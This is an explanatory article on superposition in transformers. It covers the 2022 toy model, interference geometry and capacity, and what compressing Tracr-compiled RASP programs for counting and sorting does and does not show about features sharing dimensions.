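# Superposition and feature compression in transformers that run multi-step algorithms

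## Features, dimensions and superposition

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or list items, through a stack of layers. It keeps one fixed-length vector at each position in the sequence, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. A transformer that sorts a list or follows a path through a graph has to carry its intermediate results from layer to layer in these vectors. In superposition, a vector holds more of these results than it has dimensions, because the directions that represent them overlap. This saves room, but a layer reading one result also picks up a little of the others.

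Researchers disagree about whether transformers that run algorithms store their results in superposition. Some have tested this on small transformers whose weights they construct from a written program, so that they know in advance what the network has to keep track of, but their conclusions differ. The question is hard to settle partly because several quite different arrangements look like superposition if one inspects only the activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs.

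### The residual stream

The vector at each position is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the network's starting vector at that position) and the outputs of all previous layers.

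Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several parallel heads. A head multiplies the stream at every position by a matrix to get a "value" vector, then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using weights it computes from the streams. It multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. Once the weights are fixed, this path is linear. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons. It then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A common non-linear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

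Sorting shows why the residual stream has to serve as memory. One way to sort a list is to count how many items are smaller than each item, then place each item at the position its count indicates. An early layer can compute the count and a later layer can use it. Only the stream connects the two layers, so it has to hold the count along with the item's value, its position and whatever else later steps need.

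Elhage and colleagues pointed out that information in the stream also persists until some layer writes its negative, so a result keeps taking up room even when no later step needs it. They found some MLP neurons in trained language models whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which hints that the models clear some information. They argued that room is scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons per dimension have already had the chance to write to the stream, though this count doesn't show what they write. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

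### Features, interference and superposition

A feature is a variable that the network represents, such as "this token is x" or "three items are smaller than this one". When a transformer's weights come from a written program, the features are the program's variables. For a trained network, no one has a list of the features, and the definition of a feature is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as a property that people can interpret. They instead defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but said they were not much attached to this definition.

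The common assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature i has value xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the stream is the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx,

where the columns of the matrix W are the directions. A layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ.

The first term is the value the layer needs. The second is interference, the error from other features whose directions overlap with this one. The matrix WᵀW, often called the overlap matrix, contains all these dot products. If the directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, WᵀW is the identity matrix and there is no interference.

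A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some must overlap. Among n directions of length 1, at least one pair has a dot product of size √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more, a limit known as the Welch bound. For a thousand features in a hundred dimensions, this is about 0.095. Superposition is plausible because this minimum is small. If a network can tolerate slight overlaps, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

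Features are in superposition when they outnumber the dimensions, their directions overlap, and their values can still be read back with tolerable error. The last condition is needed because any set of vectors can overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a formal version given in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). It requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder (a procedure for reading the values back from the vector) recover every feature to a stated tolerance. That wording alone also covers two overlapping features in a three-dimensional space, which has room for both without overlap, so whether features outnumber dimensions has to be checked separately.

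### The toy model of 2022

The idea of superposition is older than the name, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero vector from a few measurements. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues was the first clear demonstration they knew of in a neural network. The model is four years old and very small, with no attention and no sequence of steps, but theorists still start from it.

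The input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. S is the feature sparsity: the higher it is, the more rarely a feature is active. The network squeezes the n numbers through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and uses the same matrix to read them back:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and the bias b to reduce the loss

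L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

summed over many inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, that is, how heavily an error in that feature counts.

A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance represented more of them as they became sparser. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A larger version with 20 features and five dimensions showed the same pattern. Less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions until the features became very sparse. *Superposition as Lossy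 Compression* (2025) describes the same shift in the overlap matrix, which is close to diagonal when compression is light and has substantial off-diagonal entries when it is heavy.

Superposition does not occur in this network without the ReLU. A linear version always stored only the five most important features, because in a linear network positive and negative interference both add to the loss, and the added loss always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, suppose only one feature is active. Any inactive feature whose direction has a negative dot product with the active feature's direction gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, removing the error. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. When features are sparse, most inputs have at most one active feature, so most interference adds nothing to the loss.

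The case of two features in one dimension shows when sharing a dimension reduces error. Shi and colleagues take features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. If the network stores one feature and always reads the other as 0, the expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, the ReLU recovers both correctly except when both are active. They then cancel, both are read as 0, and the expected error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error when p is below 1/2.

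If the second feature has importance I and the first has importance 1, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and sharing the dimension gives (1 + I)p². With I = 0.1, sharing gives the lowest loss only if p is below 1/11, and above that it is best to drop the second feature. With I = 10 the threshold is again 1/11, but above it it is best to drop the first feature. (If the decoder guessed a dropped feature's average instead of 0, dropping would give a somewhat lower loss, so the thresholds would be lower.) Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a version of this problem, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. They found that the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension, or had it to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In larger models a feature can also have some other fraction of a dimension to itself, which the literature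 calls its capacity.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of these results before publication. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the map of outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions, so its exact borders are specific to the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometric patterns would.

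The assumption that features are independent is harder to apply to algorithms. A list item has one value, so "this token is 3" and "this token is 5" are never true together, while other variables always change together. In further experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was not. If only one of two such features could fit, the network stored their scaled sum and lost the difference between them. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text, and found that words that tend to appear together had directions whose interference pushed the reading towards the right answer. An account that treats all interference as noise is therefore incomplete for such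 data.

The toy model mainly concerns storage. A network stores features in superposition when it already has their values and packs them into fewer dimensions than there are features, for a later layer to read. It computes in superposition when a layer evaluates more non-linear functions than it has neurons. This is a stronger claim, and for the families of tasks that theorists have analysed, computing the outputs this way takes more width than storing them.

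### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example in a plane uses three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The Welch bound for three features in two dimensions is also 1/2, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. The readout ReLU(Wᵀh), with no bias, returns the following values.

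| Features stored (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Vector h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout is exact, whatever the feature's value. When two features are active with value 1, each is read out as 1/2. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its readout is zero. When all three are equally active, the vector is zero, the same as when none are active.

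These failures have different causes. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. They point out that the vector determines the amounts uniquely if at most two colours are present and no amount is negative. The halved values therefore come from the readout, and a more elaborate decoder could recover the original values. With all three colours present, the information is lost, because a dark red (red at 1/3) has the same vector as a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3).

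Whether a feature is readable therefore depends on the decoder, and the layers of a transformer are simple decoders. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations with a matrix, a bias and one non-linearity, much like the readout above. An attention head applies no ReLU to the values it moves, so it passes on their interference too. For two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder approaches all of it as they become rarer. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a feature from the activations) does not show that the feature is absent.

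Interference can also be positive. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active, the readout for the first is 1.31 instead of 1. When only one feature is active, the readout for each of its inactive neighbours is 0.31. The ReLU does not remove this positive interference. A negative bias can remove the false readings, but it also lowers the true ones, and the trained toy networks compensated with longer vectors.

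Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, when features are either on or off, such a readout can identify the active ones in almost all random patterns, provided that the directions are well spread and the number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n, for n features in d dimensions. Guaranteeing this for every pattern lowers the limit to the order of √d. The difference matters for an algorithm that has to be right on every input, because an arrangement that nearly always works may still fail on particular lists.

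### Arrangements that resemble superposition

Linear redundancy is the easiest phenomenon to mistake for superposition. Labelled features are linearly redundant when some of them can be computed linearly from the others, so they fit into fewer dimensions without loss. For example, a program that tracks x, y and x + y has three labelled features but needs only two dimensions to represent them. Suppose the three directions at 120 degrees represent "this token is a", "this token is b" and "this token is c", and exactly one of these is always true. Then each feature equals (2/3)(wᵢ · h) + 1/3, with no ReLU and no error, and none of the features has to be rare. If the three features were independent, no linear formula could recover them all. The vectors and the overlap matrix are the same in both cases, and the only difference is which features can occur together.

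An overlap matrix alone therefore cannot show superposition. The criterion that Elhage and colleagues proposed, that WᵀW has no inverse, cannot show it either, because it holds for both versions of the example. One has to count the independent ways in which the features vary across inputs. When a variable with k possible values is stored as k yes-or-no features, at least one feature is always redundant, because the k features sum to 1. Algorithms often use such variables. Features can also share dimensions for reasons other than lack of room. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes two unrelated topics, which share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from the days of the week, which may share a subspace because the model uses their order.

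A rotated basis is a simpler case in which neurons respond to several features. If two features are stored along one neuron each and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so reversing the rotation recovers both values exactly. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to align with individual coordinates. These coordinates have no special meaning, because one can rotate the stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

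Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, treated them as a consequence of superposition. Superposition among a layer's neurons does produce polysemantic neurons, but so does a rotated basis, so their presence does not establish superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that sparse autoencoders and related methods, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Gurnee and colleagues also had better evidence. In early layers of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that features such as the phrase "social security" corresponded to combinations of a few neurons, each of which also responded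 to many unrelated phrases. However, without a full list of the features, nobody could compare their number with the number of neurons.

Copying a feature across neurons can look much like superposition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a hypothesis in which noise during training, for example from dropout (which switches off random neurons), leads a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Those neurons may also carry other features, so they too look polysemantic. But copying uses more neurons than the features require, whereas superposition uses fewer. If one neuron is deleted, the remaining copies still hold the feature, while in a layer with tightly packed features the deletion can damage several of them at once.

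## Compressing a transformer whose features are known

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) studied superposition in a transformer whose features they knew because they had built it from their own program. Tracr is a Google DeepMind compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights and labels every dimension of the residual stream with the program variable it holds. The team then compressed the stream into fewer dimensions and tracked each labelled feature. They reported that features the program did not need disappeared and that less important ones went into superposition. As far as they knew, nobody had studied superposition in detail in transformers that run multi-step algorithms, or in models with more than two layers.

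### RASP, a language for transformer programs

Tracr's programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the language, whose operations are designed to match what transformer layers can do. A RASP variable has one value at each input position. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

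A program can compute a new value at each position from the values already there, which corresponds to an MLP layer. For example, `3*indices` on the input "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` applies a test to every pair of positions and records which positions each position should draw on. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, averaging the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 0, 15. `selector_width` counts how many positions each position has selected.

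RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues also tested whether a trained transformer can follow a RASP program. One program counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens appear in the input as often as that token does. They trained a transformer with two layers and two heads on this task, penalising both wrong outputs and attention patterns that differed from the program's, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. This shows that a transformer can learn the program's method when it is also trained to match the program's attention patterns. They found that training on the task alone sometimes produced the RASP solution too.

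### How Tracr builds the residual stream

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed in advance. It then builds an MLP or attention block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers, and writes out the weight matrices without any training.

The compiler stores each variable in one of two encodings. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (often called one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds its value. Categorical encoding is the default and usually takes more dimensions. Averages need numerical encoding, while attention in Tracr can only compare categorical variables, so a program often needs both.

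Lindner and colleagues give every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserve that subspace in every layer, even if only one layer uses the variable. The variables therefore don't interfere with each other in the compiled network. But the network uses far more dimensions than it needs, which is why compressing it is informative.

In a normal compiled attention head, a selected position has a score of 100 and an unselected one has a score of 0. The softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, spreads the weight almost evenly over the selected positions and gives the rest almost none. The weights must add up to 1 even when nothing is selected, so Tracr requires every input to start with a special token, `bos` (beginning of sequence). `bos` has a score of 50, so it receives the weight only when a position has selected nothing else.

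Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply to the residual stream, and it does not support arbitrary "and" and "or" combinations of selections. Lindner and colleagues could still compile programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, though they had to change some of the programs first.

### A forward pass through frac_prevs

Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

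```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it, so "previous" includes the current token. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

With four letters and five positions, the compiled stream has 14 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues label six for the token (`tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos` and `tokens:pad`), five for the position (`indices:0` to `indices:4`), and one each for `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and `one`. The feature `one` always equals 1, and layers use it for operations such as adding a bias. Twelve of the dimensions hold the input, and the layers compute the other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

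On the input [bos, x, a, c, x], the finished stream contains the following values. The position numbers start after `bos`.

| Feature | Source | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:bos` | Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:x` | Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:a` | Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:c` | Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `tokens:b`, `tokens:pad` | Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
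| `indices:0` | Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:1` | Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:2` | Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `indices:3` | Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `indices:4` | Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `one` | Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | MLP 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Attention 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The network alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. MLP 1 reads the token features and writes `is_x`. Attention 2 uses the position features to select positions, averages `is_x` over them, and writes the result as `frac_prevs`. At "c", for instance, it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. MLP 2 does nothing, and the network reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

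This algorithm has two working steps, and `is_x` is the only intermediate result passed between them. Most of the 14 dimensions come from the one-hot encoding of the input. With V letters and L positions, the same program needs V + L + 5 dimensions, so a larger alphabet adds features without adding steps.

### One projection for every read and write

To compress the network, Lindner and colleagues put a single matrix W between the layers and the stream. W has D rows and d columns, where D is the original number of dimensions (14 here) and d is the smaller number. If x is the row of D feature values at some position, the compressed stream holds

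h = xW,

which has only d numbers. Before a layer reads the stream, the network multiplies h by the transpose of W, and the layer receives

hWᵀ = xWWᵀ.

The layer then applies its original weights to these D numbers. The network multiplies the layer's output by W and adds the result to the stream. Every read and write uses the same W. The team trained only W and froze all the other weights, so the layers still carry out the operations the compiler gave them, but their inputs may now contain errors.

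Each row of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space, so the overlap matrix, which contains the dot products between features, is the 14 × 14 matrix WWᵀ. The paper labels its plots WᵀW, which would be a d × d matrix under its own definition of W. That label fits the toy model's convention, in which each feature is a column. The page for the released code, DeepMind's *Tracr*, describes the plot for `frac_prevs` as the dot products between embedding vectors, which confirms that it shows feature overlaps. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, and it is 0 if the compression has removed that feature.

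Training minimised the average over inputs of

L = L_out + Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|²,

where yᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network and ŷᵢ its output in the compressed one. L_out compares the final outputs, using squared error for numerical answers and cross-entropy (a standard loss for choosing between categories) for categorical ones. The sum over layers pushes the compressed network to compute the same intermediate results as the original, as well as the same answer. Lindner and colleagues weighted both terms equally and found that other weightings gave similar results. They trained each projection for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs, which took one to four hours on two processor cores.

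In the toy model, the researchers chose by hand how much an error in each feature counted, but in the compressed `frac_prevs`, the program determines each feature's importance. The layers write only `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, so there is no direct reward for preserving an input feature. The compression preserves an input feature only if some layer needs it to produce the right output.

The setup also has no ReLU when a layer reads the residual stream, like the linear version of the toy model, which never went into superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which disputes that compressed algorithms go into superposition, added a ReLU that the original Tracr compression lacked. The comparison with the linear toy model is inexact because the frozen layers contain their own non-linearities, and because an error in reading a feature adds nothing to the loss if the layer still produces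 the right output.

Elhage and colleagues suggested viewing a network in superposition as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical network in which every feature has its own dimension. In Tracr, that larger network exists, and W is the projection from it to the smaller one. However, the features keep the same directions at every depth and the frozen layers do not clear old results, so the experiment can't show a later result reusing the space of an earlier one.

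### What compression keeps in frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues compressed the network to various sizes. It solved the task essentially as well with about six or more dimensions as the original did with 14. The error rose below six.

The overlap matrix for d = 8 shows that the compressed network discarded `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c`. The program only checks whether a token is "x", so differences between the other letters don't affect its output. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves, which in the toy model's terms means a capacity close to 1. Other features, including those for position, had overlapping directions.

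The team compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that reduces the number of dimensions by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. Unlike the trained projection, PCA with the same eight dimensions did not single out the features that the task needs.

To see roughly why, suppose the four letters are equally likely and independent, and ignore `bos`. Each letter feature is then 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.19. `tokens:a` and `tokens:x` vary equally, so PCA doesn't favor the one that the program uses. `frac_prevs` is an average, and averages vary less as they cover more tokens. Over five positions, its variance is about 0.09, less than half that of `tokens:a`, although it is the network's answer. The constant `one` has no variance. The trained projection is optimized using the loss, so it can keep a feature that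 hardly varies and drop one that varies a lot.

This result supports the first half of the paper's claim quite well. Compression dropped features that the program does not use, while a method that used only the activations did not drop the same ones. The result also matches the toy model, in which unimportant features were dropped first.

### Counting the features that remain

The second half of the claim, that less important features are in superposition, depends on how many independent features are left. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the position features are sparse and never active together, the conditions under which the toy model stored features with overlapping directions. But features that exclude one another can also be linearly redundant, and redundant features can overlap without loss. The paper does not separate these two cases, but the program is simple enough that a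 reader could separate them by hand.

Of the 14 labelled features, `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c` are gone, and the program does not need `tokens:pad` either, which leaves ten. If the inputs are long enough to use all five positions, these ten are related as follows.

| Features | Number | Independent | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `indices:0` to `indices:4`, `tokens:bos`, `one` | 7 | 6 | The first six add up to `one` |
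| `tokens:x`, `is_x` | 2 | 1 after MLP 1, 2 over the whole pass | Equal once MLP 1 has run |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1 | None |
| Total | 10 | 8 after MLP 1, 9 over the whole pass | |

Every token is either `bos` or has exactly one position number, so the five position features and `tokens:bos` always add up to 1, the value of `one`. Seven features therefore fit into six dimensions without loss. A projection that does this as evenly as possible gives each feature a direction of squared length 6/7. Any two position features have a dot product of −1/7, and each position feature has a dot product of +1/7 with `one`. At the token with position 2, a layer reads `indices:2` as 6/7 + 1/7 = 1 and `indices:0` as −1/7 + 1/7 = 0. Both readings are exact, although the position features would still appear to interfere with one another in the overlap matrix.

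`tokens:x` and `is_x` are a more awkward pair. Lindner and colleagues noticed that the two share part of the space and attributed this to their carrying similar information. They added that the two are not quite the same, because `is_x` is empty until MLP 1 fills it. Suppose the two shared one direction completely, each with a squared length of 1/2. After MLP 1 has run, both are 1 at every "x", so later layers would correctly read each as 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Before that, only `tokens:x` is 1, so MLP 1 would read both as 1/2 instead of 1 and 0. A partial overlap like the one in the compressed network is a plausible compromise.

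Reading the ten features exactly at every layer requires nine dimensions, and the network had eight. The overlap between `tokens:x` and `is_x` could account for this shortage of at most one dimension. The overlap among the position features at d = 8 may therefore come entirely from how the compiler encodes positions, which makes it weak evidence for superposition. The dimension count does not prove this explanation, because training may have produced larger overlaps than the redundancy requires.

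The attention scores give another reason to suspect that the overlap is harmless. The frozen weights multiply every match by 100, so if interference makes the scores of two selected positions differ by only 0.01 before this scaling, one position gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other. The average in `frac_prevs` would then be wrong. An unselected position's score can rise quite far before it matters. Interference among the position features is therefore harmful unless it leaves the selected scores equal, which linear redundancy does automatically.

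At d = 6, redundancy among the features cannot account for all of the compression. Even without `tokens:bos` and `one`, the network would need seven independent features: five for position, `frac_prevs`, and at least one of `tokens:x` and `is_x`. (If the training inputs never reached the fifth position, it would need six.) A network that solves the task in six dimensions may tolerate some real interference between features, or it may represent position more coarsely in a way that still gives the right attention pattern. The overlap matrix that Lindner and colleagues published is for d = 8, so it does not show which of these happens at d = 6.

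### Sorting and the change of encoding

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one. The compiled network processes the input [bos, 3, 5, 4, 2] as follows.

| Step | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 selects the smaller items (number w) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention 1 writes 1/(1 + w) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| MLP 1 recovers w and writes it as `target_pos` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
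| Attention 2 writes the sorted list | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An attention head can only average, so the network has to count indirectly. In this head, `bos` has the same score as a selected item. With w smaller items, the weight on `bos` is therefore 1/(1 + w), and the head writes that number to the stream. MLP 1 inverts it to get w. In Attention 2, each position looks for the item whose `target_pos` equals its own position number and copies that item. (The program as printed uses ≤ for the comparison, which would count each item itself as well. In their description, Lindner and colleagues count only the smaller items, as the table does.)

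This network has 25 dimensions. Seven are for the token, five for the position, six for `target_pos`, five for the sorted output, one for the fraction 1/(1 + w) and one for the constant. Four of these groups are one-hot, and each adds at least one redundant feature to the finished stream.

After compression, the network sorted with almost perfect accuracy. To check whether it still sorted in the same way, Lindner and colleagues compared each layer's output with that of the original network using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average stayed at around 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, even though the layers were frozen and the loss included a term for matching layer outputs.

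They traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed one seemed to use a single dimension. (The paper attributes the single dimension to the "compiled" model, evidently a slip for "compressed".) They concluded that the compressed network had probably switched from a categorical encoding of the target position to a numerical one.

The switch makes sense as a way to save room, since it replaces six dimensions with one. A single number replaces six mutually exclusive features, so nothing needs to overlap, and the result is not superposition.

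It is less clear how the next layer uses this number. Attention 2 has to match each position with the item whose count equals it. An attention score is a product of a term from the receiving position and a term from the source position. If the source term is only a single number that grows with the count, the score for a given receiving position can only rise or fall with the count. The head could then find the smallest or the largest item, but none in between. The stream also contains a second quantity that depends on the count, the fraction 1/(1 + w), and the two numbers can be combined to give a score that peaks at any chosen count. Overlap between features could bring this fraction into the score. This explanation is a conjecture, because Lindner and colleagues inferred the numerical encoding from the layer outputs and did not work out the rest of the mechanism.

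### Whether the algorithm is still known

Tracr is useful because we know what every feature means, but the sorting result weakens this advantage for compressed networks. A row of the overlap matrix still has the label `target_pos:3`, but the compressed network may no longer use that direction to represent "this item belongs at position 3". Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels no longer serve as exact ground truth, and call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler. They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies could show how networks naturally represent a computation, without the need to reverse-engineer a whole model.

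Accuracy stayed high despite the change, so anyone who wants to interpret the overlaps in a compressed compiled network also has to compare the intermediate results. For `frac_prevs`, the overlap matrix at d = 8 fits the original program closely, since each of the features most important to the program keeps most of a dimension.

Lindner and colleagues mention that they could have compressed the model with a different projection at each layer, separate matrices for reading and writing, or trainable layer weights. Any of these would make the compressed network more flexible and perhaps more realistic, but would also make it easier for the network to depart from the program. The sorting network departed from its program even with the more restrictive procedure they chose.

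Other limits come from RASP and the compiler. RASP suits tasks with a definite output for each input, but language models produce probabilities, and some of their parts work by raising or lowering the probability of particular next tokens. RASP's selections are also all-or-nothing, while a trained head can spread its attention unevenly. Tracr builds its layers by hand and, before compression, aligns each feature with one coordinate of the stream. This makes a compiled network unusually easy to read, so an interpretability method may succeed on it by relying on a regularity that trained networks lack. InterpBench, a later benchmark, instead uses networks trained to follow known algorithms.

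Lindner and colleagues warn that findings from compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. They advise treating success on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. But a method that fails on a compiled network may still work on a trained one, because it may depend on properties that only trained networks have.

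## How less important features share dimensions

Lindner and colleagues concluded from their compression experiment that less important features go into superposition. In the compressed `frac_prevs` network, however, `tokens:x` and `is_x` also overlap, and the program needs both to produce its answer. Importance alone therefore does not determine which features share dimensions. Sharing also depends on how often the features are active, whether they are ever active together, and whether one repeats information that the rest already carry.

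### What makes a feature less important

In the toy model, importance is the weight that the researchers put on a feature's error. Training minimizes the average loss, so how often a feature is active also matters. Dropping an on/off feature with importance 10 that is active on 1% of inputs adds 0.1 to the average loss, while dropping one with importance 1 that is active on 20% of inputs adds 0.2.

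Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of frequency on its own. They trained networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.

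When all features are rare, they can share dimensions with little harm because they seldom interfere. But a single rare feature among common ones gets less room, because storing it helps the network less.

Features can also share dimensions when they are all equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the toy model under this condition. Depending on the data and the number of dimensions, the arrangement with the lowest loss may represent all the features with overlapping directions, or overlap some and leave others out. Importance cannot explain which features such a network leaves out.

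### Measuring a share of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i, with direction wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature that the network has dropped has a capacity of 0.

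If two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other. Each therefore has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and together they use one dimension. Three features at 120 degrees to each other each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and together they use two dimensions. Five features arranged in a regular pentagon each get 2/5 of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues measured the same quantity in trained toy networks and found that the values clustered at fractions like these.

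The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, m. Scherlis and colleagues prove this, and *Spectral Superposition* gives a short argument. Let F be the m × m matrix WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the directions, and suppose that these span the whole space. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ),

so Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Summed over all features, these upper limits equal the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m.

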